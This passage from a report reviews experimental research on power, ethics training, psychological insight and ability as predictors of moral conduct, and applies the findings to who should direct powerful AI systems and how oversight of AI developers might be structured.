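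Procedures such as listing the weaknesses in one's own case don't require much insight. The plaintiff can follow them without detecting her bias, or even believing that she has one. But somebody has to make her do it, because people who feel sure they are being fair see little reason to start. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with the largest blind spots also gained the least from training. Babcock and colleagues suggested that courts could require the exercise before a trial. An AI company could similarly require a team that wants to release a model to write down the best reasons against releasing it, or ask people to set the safety standard before they know whether their own model meets it.

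Either rule might help people who already want to avoid harm judge how much they are risking, but it wouldn't change what they count as harm. If a team doesn't think it matters that lonely users become dependent on a chatbot, even an honest list of its reasons against release won't include this.

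## Experiments on power and on skill in reading people

Writing down the reasons against a release does little to help a team that already knows the product is dangerous but wants the money anyway. On one view, motives like this explain most of the gap between what people know and how they act. If so, engineers who understand minds very well could still behave badly, because they want something else more than they want to do right, and their power lets them get it.

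### The revolutionary who means well

Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation of this in 2008. A chief in an ancestral tribe could take more wives and give his children more of the meat, so men who gained power and used it for themselves tended to leave more descendants. But nobody would follow a man who announced that plan, and people aren't perfect liars. Natural selection would therefore have favoured young men who honestly believed that the old chief was corrupt and that they would rule better. Once such a man is in charge, he discovers that power is pleasant and thinks it only fair that he get some reward for his work.

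*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) concludes that if seizing power seems righteous and altruistic to someone, this may not be much evidence that it would benefit anyone else. For example, suppose that half of all candidates for power would use it well, and that 95 per cent of them sincerely believe beforehand that they would, as do 90 per cent of those who would abuse it. Learning that a candidate believes this raises the chance that she would use power well from 50 to about 51 per cent.

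Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would be good for the tribe. He chose this wording because, if the rule covered only cases where a power grab *seems* beneficial, people would answer that theirs really was. He accepts that the rule will occasionally stop humans from doing something that would have helped, but he wouldn't impose it on an AI that lacked the human bias.

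Yudkowsky also describes feeling the temptation. A reporter had written an unfair article about him, and while drafting his own account, he realised he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would challenge him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure, which he recognised from what he knew of evolutionary psychology, and it passed in a few minutes. Understanding the mind may have helped in his case, but he adds that George Washington refused a crown without knowing any evolutionary psychology. One reader pointed out that people who know about a temptation like to collect stories of resisting it. Yudkowsky replied that we should praise each refusal but not trust the person with unchecked power afterwards.

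Yudkowsky himself mentions that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, which fits poorly with a story about chiefs. Another reader objected that some tyrants may have had harmful ideals from the beginning, so that power only let them act on those ideals. No experiment can show what happened in ancestral tribes, but researchers can test whether people who gain power use it for themselves, whether they had previously condemned doing so, and whether good character makes them less likely to do so.

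### Leaders with real money to divide

Observing real leaders doesn't settle whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be more eager to become leaders. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by choosing leaders at random. They recruited 478 students from a Swiss business school and assigned 162 of them to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how much they and their followers would be paid. The followers were in the same room but had no say.

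Bendahan and colleagues varied leaders' power by giving them either one follower or three, and either three options or four. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. Leaders could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points while their followers lost 60 in total. The fourth option gave leaders an extra 150 points, and their followers lost 180. Leaders earned between about $12 and $21 for 15 minutes.

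Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game with business students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows the share of leaders who enriched themselves at the group's expense. The figures for the first study are estimates from a statistical model.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
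|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both studies, leaders with more options behaved more selfishly. Having more followers had an effect only in the first. The effect of options stopped being statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included about a dozen students from sessions too small to guarantee anonymity. The researchers suggest that leaders may be less willing to exploit followers they can identify.

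Power in this game also differs from power in general. The fourth option offered three times as much extra money as the third, and people may find a bigger prize harder to refuse. When a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost 20, whereas a single follower would have lost 60, so leaders may have felt they were doing less harm. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to politicians who steal a little from each taxpayer.

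### Breaking one's own rule

In a second experiment, before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked students what a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3 per cent named the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. They then made 168 students leaders, each of whom took fifteen decisions. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After five decisions, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten, those 72 also received the fourth option.

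Most leaders had rejected the selfish option when asked beforehand. In the last ten decisions, 47 per cent of leaders whose power stayed the same never chose a selfish option, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. Leaders earned $59 on average, which is considerable for a student but still modest.

This supports part of Yudkowsky's account. Nearly everyone endorsed the same standard beforehand, so endorsing it was a very poor guide to who would keep to it. But the students had said what a leader *should* do, not what they expected to do themselves. The game also left little room for self-deception, because leaders could see exactly how much the others would lose from each choice. Their behaviour looks more like Aristotle's weakness of will than like the sincere revolutionary's gradual change of heart.

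The students had also filled in a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. Those who scored higher for honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of gaining power. The experiment had 168 leaders, so it could have missed a modest protective effect. Choosing honest leaders still seems worthwhile because they start out making fewer selfish choices, but this experiment gives no reason to think they can safely be given more power.

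Gaining power made leaders more selfish, especially those with high testosterone in their saliva. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that power makes such people feel more entitled. Leaders with low testosterone also became more selfish, so a hormone test would not identify people who are safe to put in charge.

Power may also affect how people think about right and wrong. Giurge and colleagues told students their roles, then gave them three moral dilemmas before they chose their payments. One dilemma was whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose. The students ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. Those with three followers gave less weight to principles of justice and the common good, by about six or seven points out of 100, although the dilemmas had nothing to do with the game. It is unclear whether this made them more selfish, because the result depended on the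 statistical model. If power does change moral reasoning, a company that tests a candidate's moral reasoning before promoting her may learn little about how she will reason afterwards.

In *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace*, Wiltermuth and Flynn (2012) found that people who felt powerful recommended harsher punishments for wrongdoers. The researchers attribute this to a greater sense of moral clarity. A leader who became more certain without becoming more accurate would be hard to argue with. But the participants were judging other people, so the experiments don't show whether power makes leaders equally certain about their own conduct.

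### Whether good character decides

Bendahan and colleagues had expected honesty to protect leaders partly because of an earlier study of moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's self-image. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues argued that power makes people more selfish if their moral identity is weak and less selfish if it is strong.

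Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes research in which participants were asked how important it was to them to have traits such as being caring, fair and generous. In one experiment, 102 undergraduates wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. The researchers then told them that they shared a pool of 500 points with other people and could each take up to ten. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody would win.

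Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and students with a strong one took about 5.5. The students with a strong moral identity who had written about power also showed more awareness of how their choices affected other people. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern. Among people with a weak moral identity, assertive people were more likely than unassertive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week. Among people with a strong moral identity, assertive people were less likely to say so.

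These results fit a broader idea, discussed in the 2013 research review *Interpersonal Power*, that power frees people to act on their existing inclinations. Culture may affect those inclinations. The magazine Nautilus describes research in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less so.

If DeCelles and colleagues are right, we can learn more from people's sincere descriptions of themselves than Yudkowsky's account suggests. This may be because they asked people how much morality mattered to them and got a range of answers, whereas nearly all the Swiss students agreed about what a responsible leader should do. But DeCelles and colleagues' result depends on a method that other researchers have good reason to doubt.

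### Remembering power and having it

Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes how the psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues used the method in 2003. Half of their 66 participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and the other half about a time when someone had power over them. The exercise takes a few minutes and needs no money or followers, which helps explain why so many psychologists have used it.

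Remembering power may not have the same effects as having it. Giurge and colleagues also point out that the essay can reveal the study's purpose. A student who has just described being in charge may guess how powerful people are supposed to behave and act accordingly. The money game avoids this because leaders see only their own options and don't know that other leaders have more or fewer.

Some researchers have questioned whether the effects of these essays replicate. Galinsky and his co-authors responded with four experiments in which the effects shrank or reversed when participants found it hard to recall an episode of power. This might explain some failed replications, since people in one place may have more such memories than people in another. But researchers could also use this explanation to excuse any failed replication, unless they measure how easily participants remember.

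FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat an experiment on power and ambivalence. A single failure proves little, but DeCelles and colleagues' experiment was also fairly small for its purpose. They had to show that moral identity made a difference in one group of about fifty students but not in another, and such comparisons usually need far more people than a simple comparison of averages.

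It is still quite plausible that people who care about morality use power better. But in the experiment with real power and real money, the closest trait measured was honesty, which did not noticeably protect leaders. A better test would measure people's moral identity first and then give them real power.

### Skill with emotions

Skill in understanding people can also serve good or bad motives. *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, by Stéphane Côté and colleagues (2011), reports two studies of emotion-regulation knowledge, or knowing how to manage emotions so that a situation turns out well. This knowledge is a practical form of what this report calls technical understanding of mind.

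In the first study, participants took points from a shared pool, much as in DeCelles and colleagues' experiment. People with a strong moral identity left more for the others, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. The second study measured Machiavellianism, for example by asking whether people agreed that anyone who completely trusts others is asking for trouble. Machiavellian people were more likely to say they had treated colleagues badly, such as by embarrassing someone in public, and this link was also stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions.

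The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* quotes Côté's conclusion that "Emotional intelligence is not character." It also mentions earlier research in which bullies were good at identifying what caused other people's emotions. In their review *Negative Effects and Mechanisms of Emotional Intelligence*, Sun, Tian and Li (2019) list emotional manipulation among the harmful effects of emotional intelligence at work, and say researchers have tended to overlook these effects.

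Côté and colleagues didn't teach anyone about emotions, so they can't show that the knowledge caused the difference. The participants also reported their own bad behaviour. Someone who understands emotions well may be more likely to notice that she has humiliated a colleague, and so may report more incidents than someone equally cruel but less perceptive. This is less of a problem for the first study, which measured what people took.

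The simplest interpretation is that understanding minds amplifies the motives someone already has. Suppose that nine members of a team would each do 1 unit of good and the tenth would do 4 units of harm, for a net 5 units of good. If a course on emotions doubles everyone's effectiveness, the nine do 18 units of good and the tenth does 8 units of harm, for a net 10. For most purposes, that increase is enough to call the course a success. But the tenth person now does twice as much harm, which matters more if that person runs the team or if nobody can undo the harm.

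Amplification would explain why people disagree so strongly about whether understanding minds makes people better. Their views would depend on whether they had mostly seen psychological insight used by kind therapists or by a manipulative boss. The idea applies less clearly to AI engineers, who may know how to train a model but not how to calm an angry colleague. Their technical skill could still amplify their motives by giving them a powerful system to direct.

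### Who may direct a powerful AI

*Moral hazards in AGI development*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas about AI, discusses how programmers directing an advanced AGI might be tempted to declare themselves "God-Emperors". Yudkowsky gives this as one reason for eventually wanting an AI that follows something like CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) instead of human commands, since its programmers would face the temptation for a shorter time. But he thinks building such an AI first would be too dangerous for other reasons, so people would have to direct the system for some time.

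Yudkowsky warns that overseers appointed as a safeguard would face the same moral hazard as the programmers, and might be even less trustworthy. He therefore proposes that both groups should have to agree before the AI carries out a task. Suppose that each group independently has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to use the AI for an abusive task. The risk is 20 per cent if only one group is in charge and 4 per cent if both must agree. It is 36 per cent if either group can act alone, so adding overseers who can do so increases the risk.

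The agreement also has to be necessary in practice. Yudkowsky gives the example of overseers who could redevelop the technology within a month so that it responded only to them. They would formally need the programmers' consent, but they could ignore a refusal. Programmers who kept a private copy of the system could likewise ignore a refusal from the overseers.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. In the money game, a leader who needed an overseer's consent to take the extra 150 points could offer the overseer 50 of them. Both would gain, and the followers would still lose 180. Overseers would work better if they represented the people who stood to lose, or at least could not share in the profits. This also applies to the boards and outside evaluators that AI companies appoint. Requiring two groups to agree would also block some good tasks. If each group independently rejects 10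 per cent of them by mistake, the AI will carry out only 81 per cent.

Bendahan and colleagues recommend that organisations limit leaders' discretion and keep them in check. Their results support restricting what an AI's directors can order it to do, instead of relying on the directors' good character. Such limits wouldn't remove every temptation. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links lower power to more self-promotional lying, and a company that has fallen behind its rivals might exaggerate how safe its models are.

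Outsiders must also decide how much to trust people who say they would use such power well. In an 1887 letter quoted in Econlib's *The Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, the historian Lord Acton rejected the idea that we should judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. He thought the presumption should be against people with power, and should grow stronger as their power increased. The experiments support asking for safeguards before someone has done anything wrong, since so many students broke a rule they had recently endorsed. They don't justify Acton's further claim that great men are almost always bad.

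### From student games to powerful AI

A student deciding whether to take a few extra dollars is in a very different position from someone directing a powerful AI. The students were anonymous, risked no punishment and never had to face the people they had exploited. An AI company's leaders have reputations, colleagues and lawyers, and some of them might never cheat in a way a newspaper could discover. Someone who would take 50 points from a stranger might still refuse to do anything that could kill people.

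The games also differ from real companies in ways that make the results look too reassuring. Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random, while people who run large companies have usually competed for the position. Companies can also spread harm across many more people. When a leader had three followers, each follower lost 20 points, but a company that took a dollar's worth of value from each of 100 million users could make $100 million without any of them noticing much.

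Self-deception would also be easier. The students saw the cost of each choice in exact figures, but nobody can calculate what will happen if one company controls a powerful AI, so its leaders can sincerely believe that everyone will benefit. Giurge and colleagues quote Andy Fastow, the former finance chief of the energy company Enron, who said he had thought he was doing a good thing by helping the company meet its quarterly targets. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he may also have believed it at the time.

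The students' power ended with the experiment, and none of them could use their winnings to keep it. A person who directed a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to use it against the people who were supposed to stop them. The kind of lapse that cost a follower a few dollars in the laboratory could then have permanent effects, which no experiment with volunteers can reproduce.

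## Whether training in ethics or psychology changes conduct

Most volunteers in the bias and power experiments had received no more than a few hours of relevant teaching. An ethics professor may have thought about right and wrong for thirty years, and a clinical psychologist spends the working day trying to understand other people's minds. If such knowledge improves conduct, these groups should behave better than others of similar age and education.

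### Ethics professors

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in five American states. The professors rated actions on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good" and said what they did themselves. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check some of the answers against voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. To check others, they sent the professors up to three emails, over almost a year, that seemed to come from students.

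An earlier manuscript of the study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), gives the results issue by issue.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said giving away 10% of one's income is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
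| Average share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Said not registering as an organ donor is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Had registered as a donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Emails answered, out of three | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

In a survey of professors by Schwitzgebel and Rust, ethicists held the strictest views on meat, charity and organ donation, but behaved much like the other professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust also listed seven things that most philosophers in the survey approved of, such as voting, giving blood and speaking to one's mother at least once a month, and gave each professor a point for each one they did. Ethicists averaged 4.4 points, other philosophers 4.3 and other professors 4.5.

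The checks showed that professors overstated their own good conduct. Of the 122 who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three test messages, only 31 per cent had replied to all three. Some later explained that they had meant emails from students whose names they knew. Ethicists gave suspicious answers as often as other philosophers did.

The strongest evidence that ethicists behave better concerns eating meat. Some 27 per cent said they never ate mammals, compared with 13 per cent of professors outside philosophy. People who said they rarely ate meat had eaten it the previous evening more often than their answers implied. This was equally true of all three groups, so ethicists may really eat a little less meat. With about 200 people in each group, the survey could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points on any one question.

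Over all the issues, ethicists' opinions matched their behaviour about as well as those of the other two groups. Their match was unusually close on voting but the weakest of the three on charity. If ethicists mainly used their skill to justify what they already do, we would expect a closer match overall. The results on charity and organ donation look more like people discovering a duty and then doing little about it. Or people who already hold strict views may be more likely to become ethicists, in which case studying ethics changed neither their opinions nor their conduct.

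Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and fixed their plan in advance. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on nearly every issue, and they expressed more lenient views on some. But they were stricter about meat and reported eating less of it. This finding relies on self-reports, and as one exception among many comparisons it might be chance, although it is consistent with the hint in the American figures.

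Schwitzgebel and Rust also surveyed philosophers at a conference, most of whom said the ethicists in their own department behaved no better than colleagues who worked on metaphysics or the theory of knowledge. Ethics books go missing from university libraries more often than other philosophy books, though students may be the ones taking them. Environmental ethicists, however, did leave less rubbish behind in their meeting rooms. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, an overview of this work, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists on average behave indistinguishably from other professors.

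None of these studies can show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had studied chemistry instead. Someone might take up ethics because she worries about her own selfishness, and improve only enough to reach the average. Ethicists may also aim to be about as good as the people around them, so that they adopt more demanding moral views but still behave like their colleagues. If so, a company's ethicists might go along with the rest of the staff even when they think the staff are wrong.

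### Clinical psychologists and the Berlin wisdom tasks

Ethicists study morality, which may be quite different from understanding people. The most direct evidence that understanding minds makes people wiser comes from research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin on clinical psychologists.

Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, describe the method. A participant hears about an invented person's problem. For example, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, or someone's friend telephones to say that he has decided to kill himself. The participant thinks aloud about what the person should consider and do. Trained judges then read a transcript and mark it from 1 to 7 on each of five criteria:

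- knowledge of facts about human nature and the course of life
- knowledge of how to do things, such as giving advice or weighing one goal against another
- attention to the person's circumstances, past and future
- tolerance of the different values that people and societies hold
- awareness of how much is uncertain, and ideas for coping with it

Someone who simply forbids the girl to marry would score poorly. A better response might be to ask whether she is seriously ill or lives somewhere that early marriage is normal, and to acknowledge that 15-year-olds often change their minds. The researchers generally call an answer wise only if it scores above 5 on every criterion, so scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 4 would not be enough.

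In *Occupational settings facilitating wisdom-related knowledge*, Smith, Staudinger and Baltes (1994) gave two such problems to 24 female clinical psychologists, 12 aged 26 to 37 and 12 aged 65 to 82. The psychologists scored higher than people of similar age and education who worked in other fields. But across this study and an earlier one, the psychologists averaged only 3.8, close to the middle of the scale and far below the standard for wisdom.

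People who are already good with other people's troubles may be more likely to become clinical psychologists. Staudinger, Maciel and colleagues (1998), in *What predicts wisdom-related performance?*, tested for this by giving intelligence and personality tests to 36 clinical psychologists and 54 other professionals. Profession by itself still accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in wisdom scores, more than anything else they measured. This makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a standard personality test won't show whether people already confided in someone before they trained.

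The scoring may also favour psychologists, because psychologists designed it. To test this, the Berlin group scored 21 public figures, none of them psychologists, whom a panel without psychologists had nominated as wise. They did at least as well as the clinicians. Even so, the training overlaps with the test, because knowledge of human nature is one of the five criteria. A psychologist therefore earns marks for her technical understanding of the mind whether or not it has made her wiser.

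A bigger difficulty is that the tasks measure advice. In research on Solomon's paradox, people reasoned more wisely about a friend's problems than about their own. The daughter who frightened her father into signing over his house might give a stranger excellent advice about ageing parents. None of the five criteria directly measures whether she would use her insight for anyone's good. Baltes and Staudinger had assumed that people who met the criteria would also have good intentions, and they were considering whether to make good intentions a separate criterion.

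The clinicians' advantage is still useful evidence about practical wisdom, or at least about the part of it that involves knowing what to consider. The advantage probably comes from years of hearing how people's lives go wrong. General experience doesn't seem to be enough, because the Berlin group found no improvement in scores between the ages of 25 and 75 among 533 adults. But scores rose by almost one standard deviation when participants discussed a problem with someone they knew well and then had time to think before answering. An AI engineer who studies how networks learn gets little of the clinicians' kind of experience, but she could easily discuss a hard decision with someone.

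### Economics students

Economists also study how people decide, and their simplest models assume that people look after their own interests. Students who spend years with these models might start to behave as the models assume, so learning an account of the mind could make people worse.

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for up to $3 each. Each player earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Economics students defected about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for other students. The gap nearly disappeared when players could promise each other to cooperate. In a separate survey, about 9 per cent of economics professors said they gave nothing to charity, more than twice the share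 in any other field.

Frank and colleagues also tried to separate training from selection. At the start and end of a term, they asked students whether they would, for example, return a lost envelope containing $100. Students whose economics lecturer specialised in game theory became somewhat more cynical than students taking astronomy. But the study covered only three classes, which the students had chosen for themselves, and the questions were hypothetical.

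Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen (1996) replied by leaving envelopes, each containing $10, in classrooms. Students in economics classes returned 56 per cent of them and students in other classes 31 per cent. The study used only 32 envelopes in each kind of class and couldn't identify who picked them up, so it can't show that economists are unusually honest, but it weakens the claim that they are unusually dishonest.

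Larger studies mostly suggest that less generous students are more likely to choose economics. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) used records from the University of Zurich, where students decide every term whether to pay a few francs into two funds for other students. Economics students gave less often, but they already did so when they enrolled. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found much the same for economics majors at the University of Washington, but students in other subjects seemed to become less generous after taking an economics course. Daniele Girardi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Economics Make You Selfish?*, measured students' generosity with real money before and after four different microeconomics courses and compared the changes with those in students who weren't taking economics. They found no discernible effect, regardless of course content.

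The original gap in the prisoner's dilemma was 21 percentage points, but most of it was probably there before the students began studying economics. The figure alone therefore overstates the harm done by studying economics. Nobody tested the Berlin clinicians before their training, so the same caution applies to them.

### A class on the ethics of meat

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by deciding who gets taught, but they rarely do this and then measure behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* and found two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies whose data on student donations he could reanalyse. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, but he thought there was too little research to conclude much.

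For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Cokelet and Peter Singer, who has argued against eating meat for decades, expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, who had studied the ethics professors, expected no measurable change.

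For one week, some student discussion groups considered the ethics of eating meat, and others considered the ethics of giving to charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of farm animals. They debated it for fifty minutes and could also watch a short film with footage of factory farms. The researchers later obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students.

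| Purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Students who discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| Students who discussed charity | 52% | 52% |

The change came from many students buying somewhat less meat, and the receipts showed only one clear convert to vegetarianism. The effect didn't seem to fade over the following weeks, although there were too few purchases to be sure. Opinions also changed. About a week after the class, 43 per cent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity groups.

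This is impressive for one article and an hour's discussion, but there are reasons for caution. Assignment to groups was close to random in the spring courses and more haphazard in the autumn. Each student made many purchases, so the evidence is much weaker than 13,642 independent choices would be. An analysis that allowed for this still found an effect, though its size was very uncertain. Every student also received a $10 voucher for one restaurant. Only a third used it, and of those, 10 per cent in each group chose a meal without meat.

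Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, found a similar result with a new group of students. Meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases among 113 students who had taken the class, and stayed level among 226 who had not been in the courses at all. Those 226 were a weaker control, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the two studies agree.

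Nobody knows which part of the class worked. In the second study, half the students saw a film and half didn't, and their opinions afterwards did not differ, so the arguments and discussion were probably enough to change opinions. But opinion was only weakly related to behaviour in the first study, with a correlation of −0.13 between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and the share of a student's purchases that contained meat. Some students may have bought less meat because they lost their appetite for it, or because other people in the room didn't eat it. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and agreement with the article ranged from 27 per cent among one assistant's students to 59 per cent among another's.

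The effect may also be limited to meat. Students who read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of saving lives were, if anything, slightly less inclined than other students to give up luxuries. They may have resented the demand, or realised from the article how much they would have to give up.

Students changed what they ate after an hour of discussion, while professors who have taught the same arguments for years eat much like their colleagues. The professors may have already changed when they were students. The students may also have learned from the discussion that their classmates disapproved of eating meat, whereas professors already know what their colleagues eat.

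### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version. They told the rest only that it was built on strong ethical standards.

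Everyone then chose between two actions, or said they were unsure, in 11 situations. Most came from questions programmers had asked online, about matters such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only while regulators were testing them. About 40 per cent of the professionals were willing to write such software, and those who had seen the code of ethics were no less willing than the others. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. But students who follow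 such news may have been more scrupulous already.

It is tempting to conclude that a discussion changes people and a document doesn't. The two experiments can't establish this, because they differed in too many other ways:

| | Class on meat | Code of ethics |
|---|---|---|
| What participants got | An argument about one practice, and a debate | General principles to read |
| What the control group got | A different topic | A reminder of strong ethical standards |
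| What the researchers measured | Purchases with the students' own money | Answers to imaginary dilemmas |
| How hard it was to apply | Choose another dish | Work out what the principles imply |

The developers in the control group, like the others, had just read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code of ethics adds to that reminder. The researchers had also picked situations that divided people in a trial run, and in a hard case a general principle may support either choice.

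The study was also small. With about fifty professionals in each half, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a question. On one question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of professionals who had seen the code and 50 per cent of the others chose the same action, but that gap wasn't significant after the researchers allowed for testing 11 questions. If the code had changed answers by about 7 points, as much as the meat class changed purchases, McNamara and colleagues would almost certainly have missed it.

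The safest reading is that showing people a code of ethics has no large effect on what they say they would do, while teaching them about one specific harm can slightly change what they do. An AI company that wanted to influence its engineers might therefore do better to spend an hour teaching them how its product affects lonely users than to give them a statement of principles. But a student gives up very little by buying a different lunch, while an engineer who objects to a product may be risking her job.

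### General ability

AI researchers differ from other people in ability as well as training. On average, they are unusually able, and the results of the numerical model described earlier depended heavily on how closely ability and moral soundness are correlated. No study has measured that correlation directly, but several have measured parts of it.

The clearest link between IQ and conduct is in crime. *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (1996), by an American Psychological Association task force led by Ulric Neisser, cited a large Danish study in which the correlation between IQ and the number of juvenile offences was −0.19, so IQ accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in offending. Allowing for social class reduced the correlation only to −0.17. In New Zealand, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva (1988) found that young people who admitted offences the police didn't know about also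 had lower IQs than those who reported none, which suggests that the link doesn't exist only because clever offenders are better at avoiding arrest.

These figures probably overstate any effect of ability on conscience. Children who struggle at school can expect fewer good jobs, so they have less to lose by breaking the law. Impulsive children do worse on tests and also get into more trouble. An able adult with a good salary has little reason to steal a car, and the offences open to her, such as misleading investors, seldom appear in studies of juvenile crime.

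Erik Gonzalez-Mulé, Michael Mount and In-Sue Oh (2014) combined many studies of employees and found almost no correlation (about −0.02) between general mental ability and harmful behaviour at work, such as theft. The correlation with helpful behaviour, such as assisting colleagues, was 0.23. This may not reflect goodwill alone, because helping at work also takes competence, and the supervisors who supply the ratings may think better of able staff in general.

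Correlations between personality and intelligence are similarly small. In *Personality and Intelligence* (2022), Jeromy Anglim and colleagues analysed results from more than 160,000 people. Among the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, openness to experience had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.20, followed by neuroticism at −0.09. Agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, therefore had a weaker correlation than either. In the Berlin research, intelligence by itself accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in wisdom scores.

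Reasoning ability makes a much bigger difference when people deal with each other repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into groups by their scores on a reasoning test and had each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. All the groups cooperated about equally often at first. The high-scoring groups then moved towards almost full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the others. More agreeable and more conscientious groups also cooperated more, but only for a while.

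The scoring in such games suggests why. Suppose each round has a three in four chance of leading to another, so that a game lasts four rounds on average. Two cooperators get 48 points each per round. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 for that round, but from then on both defect and get 25 each per round. Cooperating throughout earns 4 × 48 = 192 points on average, and defecting at once earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Even a completely selfish player should therefore cooperate if he thinks beyond the present round. When the researchers made the games likely to end sooner, the difference between the groups disappeared.

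So the more intelligent players were better at seeing that cooperation was in their interest. That skill is useful in a colleague or business partner, since most working life consists of repeated dealings with people who can retaliate. It is less reassuring in someone so powerful that nobody can retaliate, because the same skill would let him see that he no longer needs to cooperate.

Overall, a correlation between 0 and 0.2 seems plausible for ability and moral conduct in the general population. In the earlier model, a very skilled project leader would then have a 50 to 73 per cent chance of being morally sounder than the median person, before accounting for ambition or any other factor.

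Within an AI company the correlation would be even weaker, because everyone there has high ability. If it is 0.2 in the whole population, it falls to about 0.07 among people at least 2 standard deviations above average in ability. A manager could therefore learn almost nothing about which of two researchers to trust from knowing which is more able.

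## What surveys show about the values of AI researchers

Ability reveals little about character, but a survey can record what AI researchers say their priorities are, how far they agree with the public, and whether they know the main arguments about the risks of their work. It can't establish whether their priorities are right or whether they act on them. Professors, for example, overstated how reliably they answered their students' emails. An employee who signs a public letter, as some staff of AI companies did in 2026, may be taking a risk that survey respondents don't.

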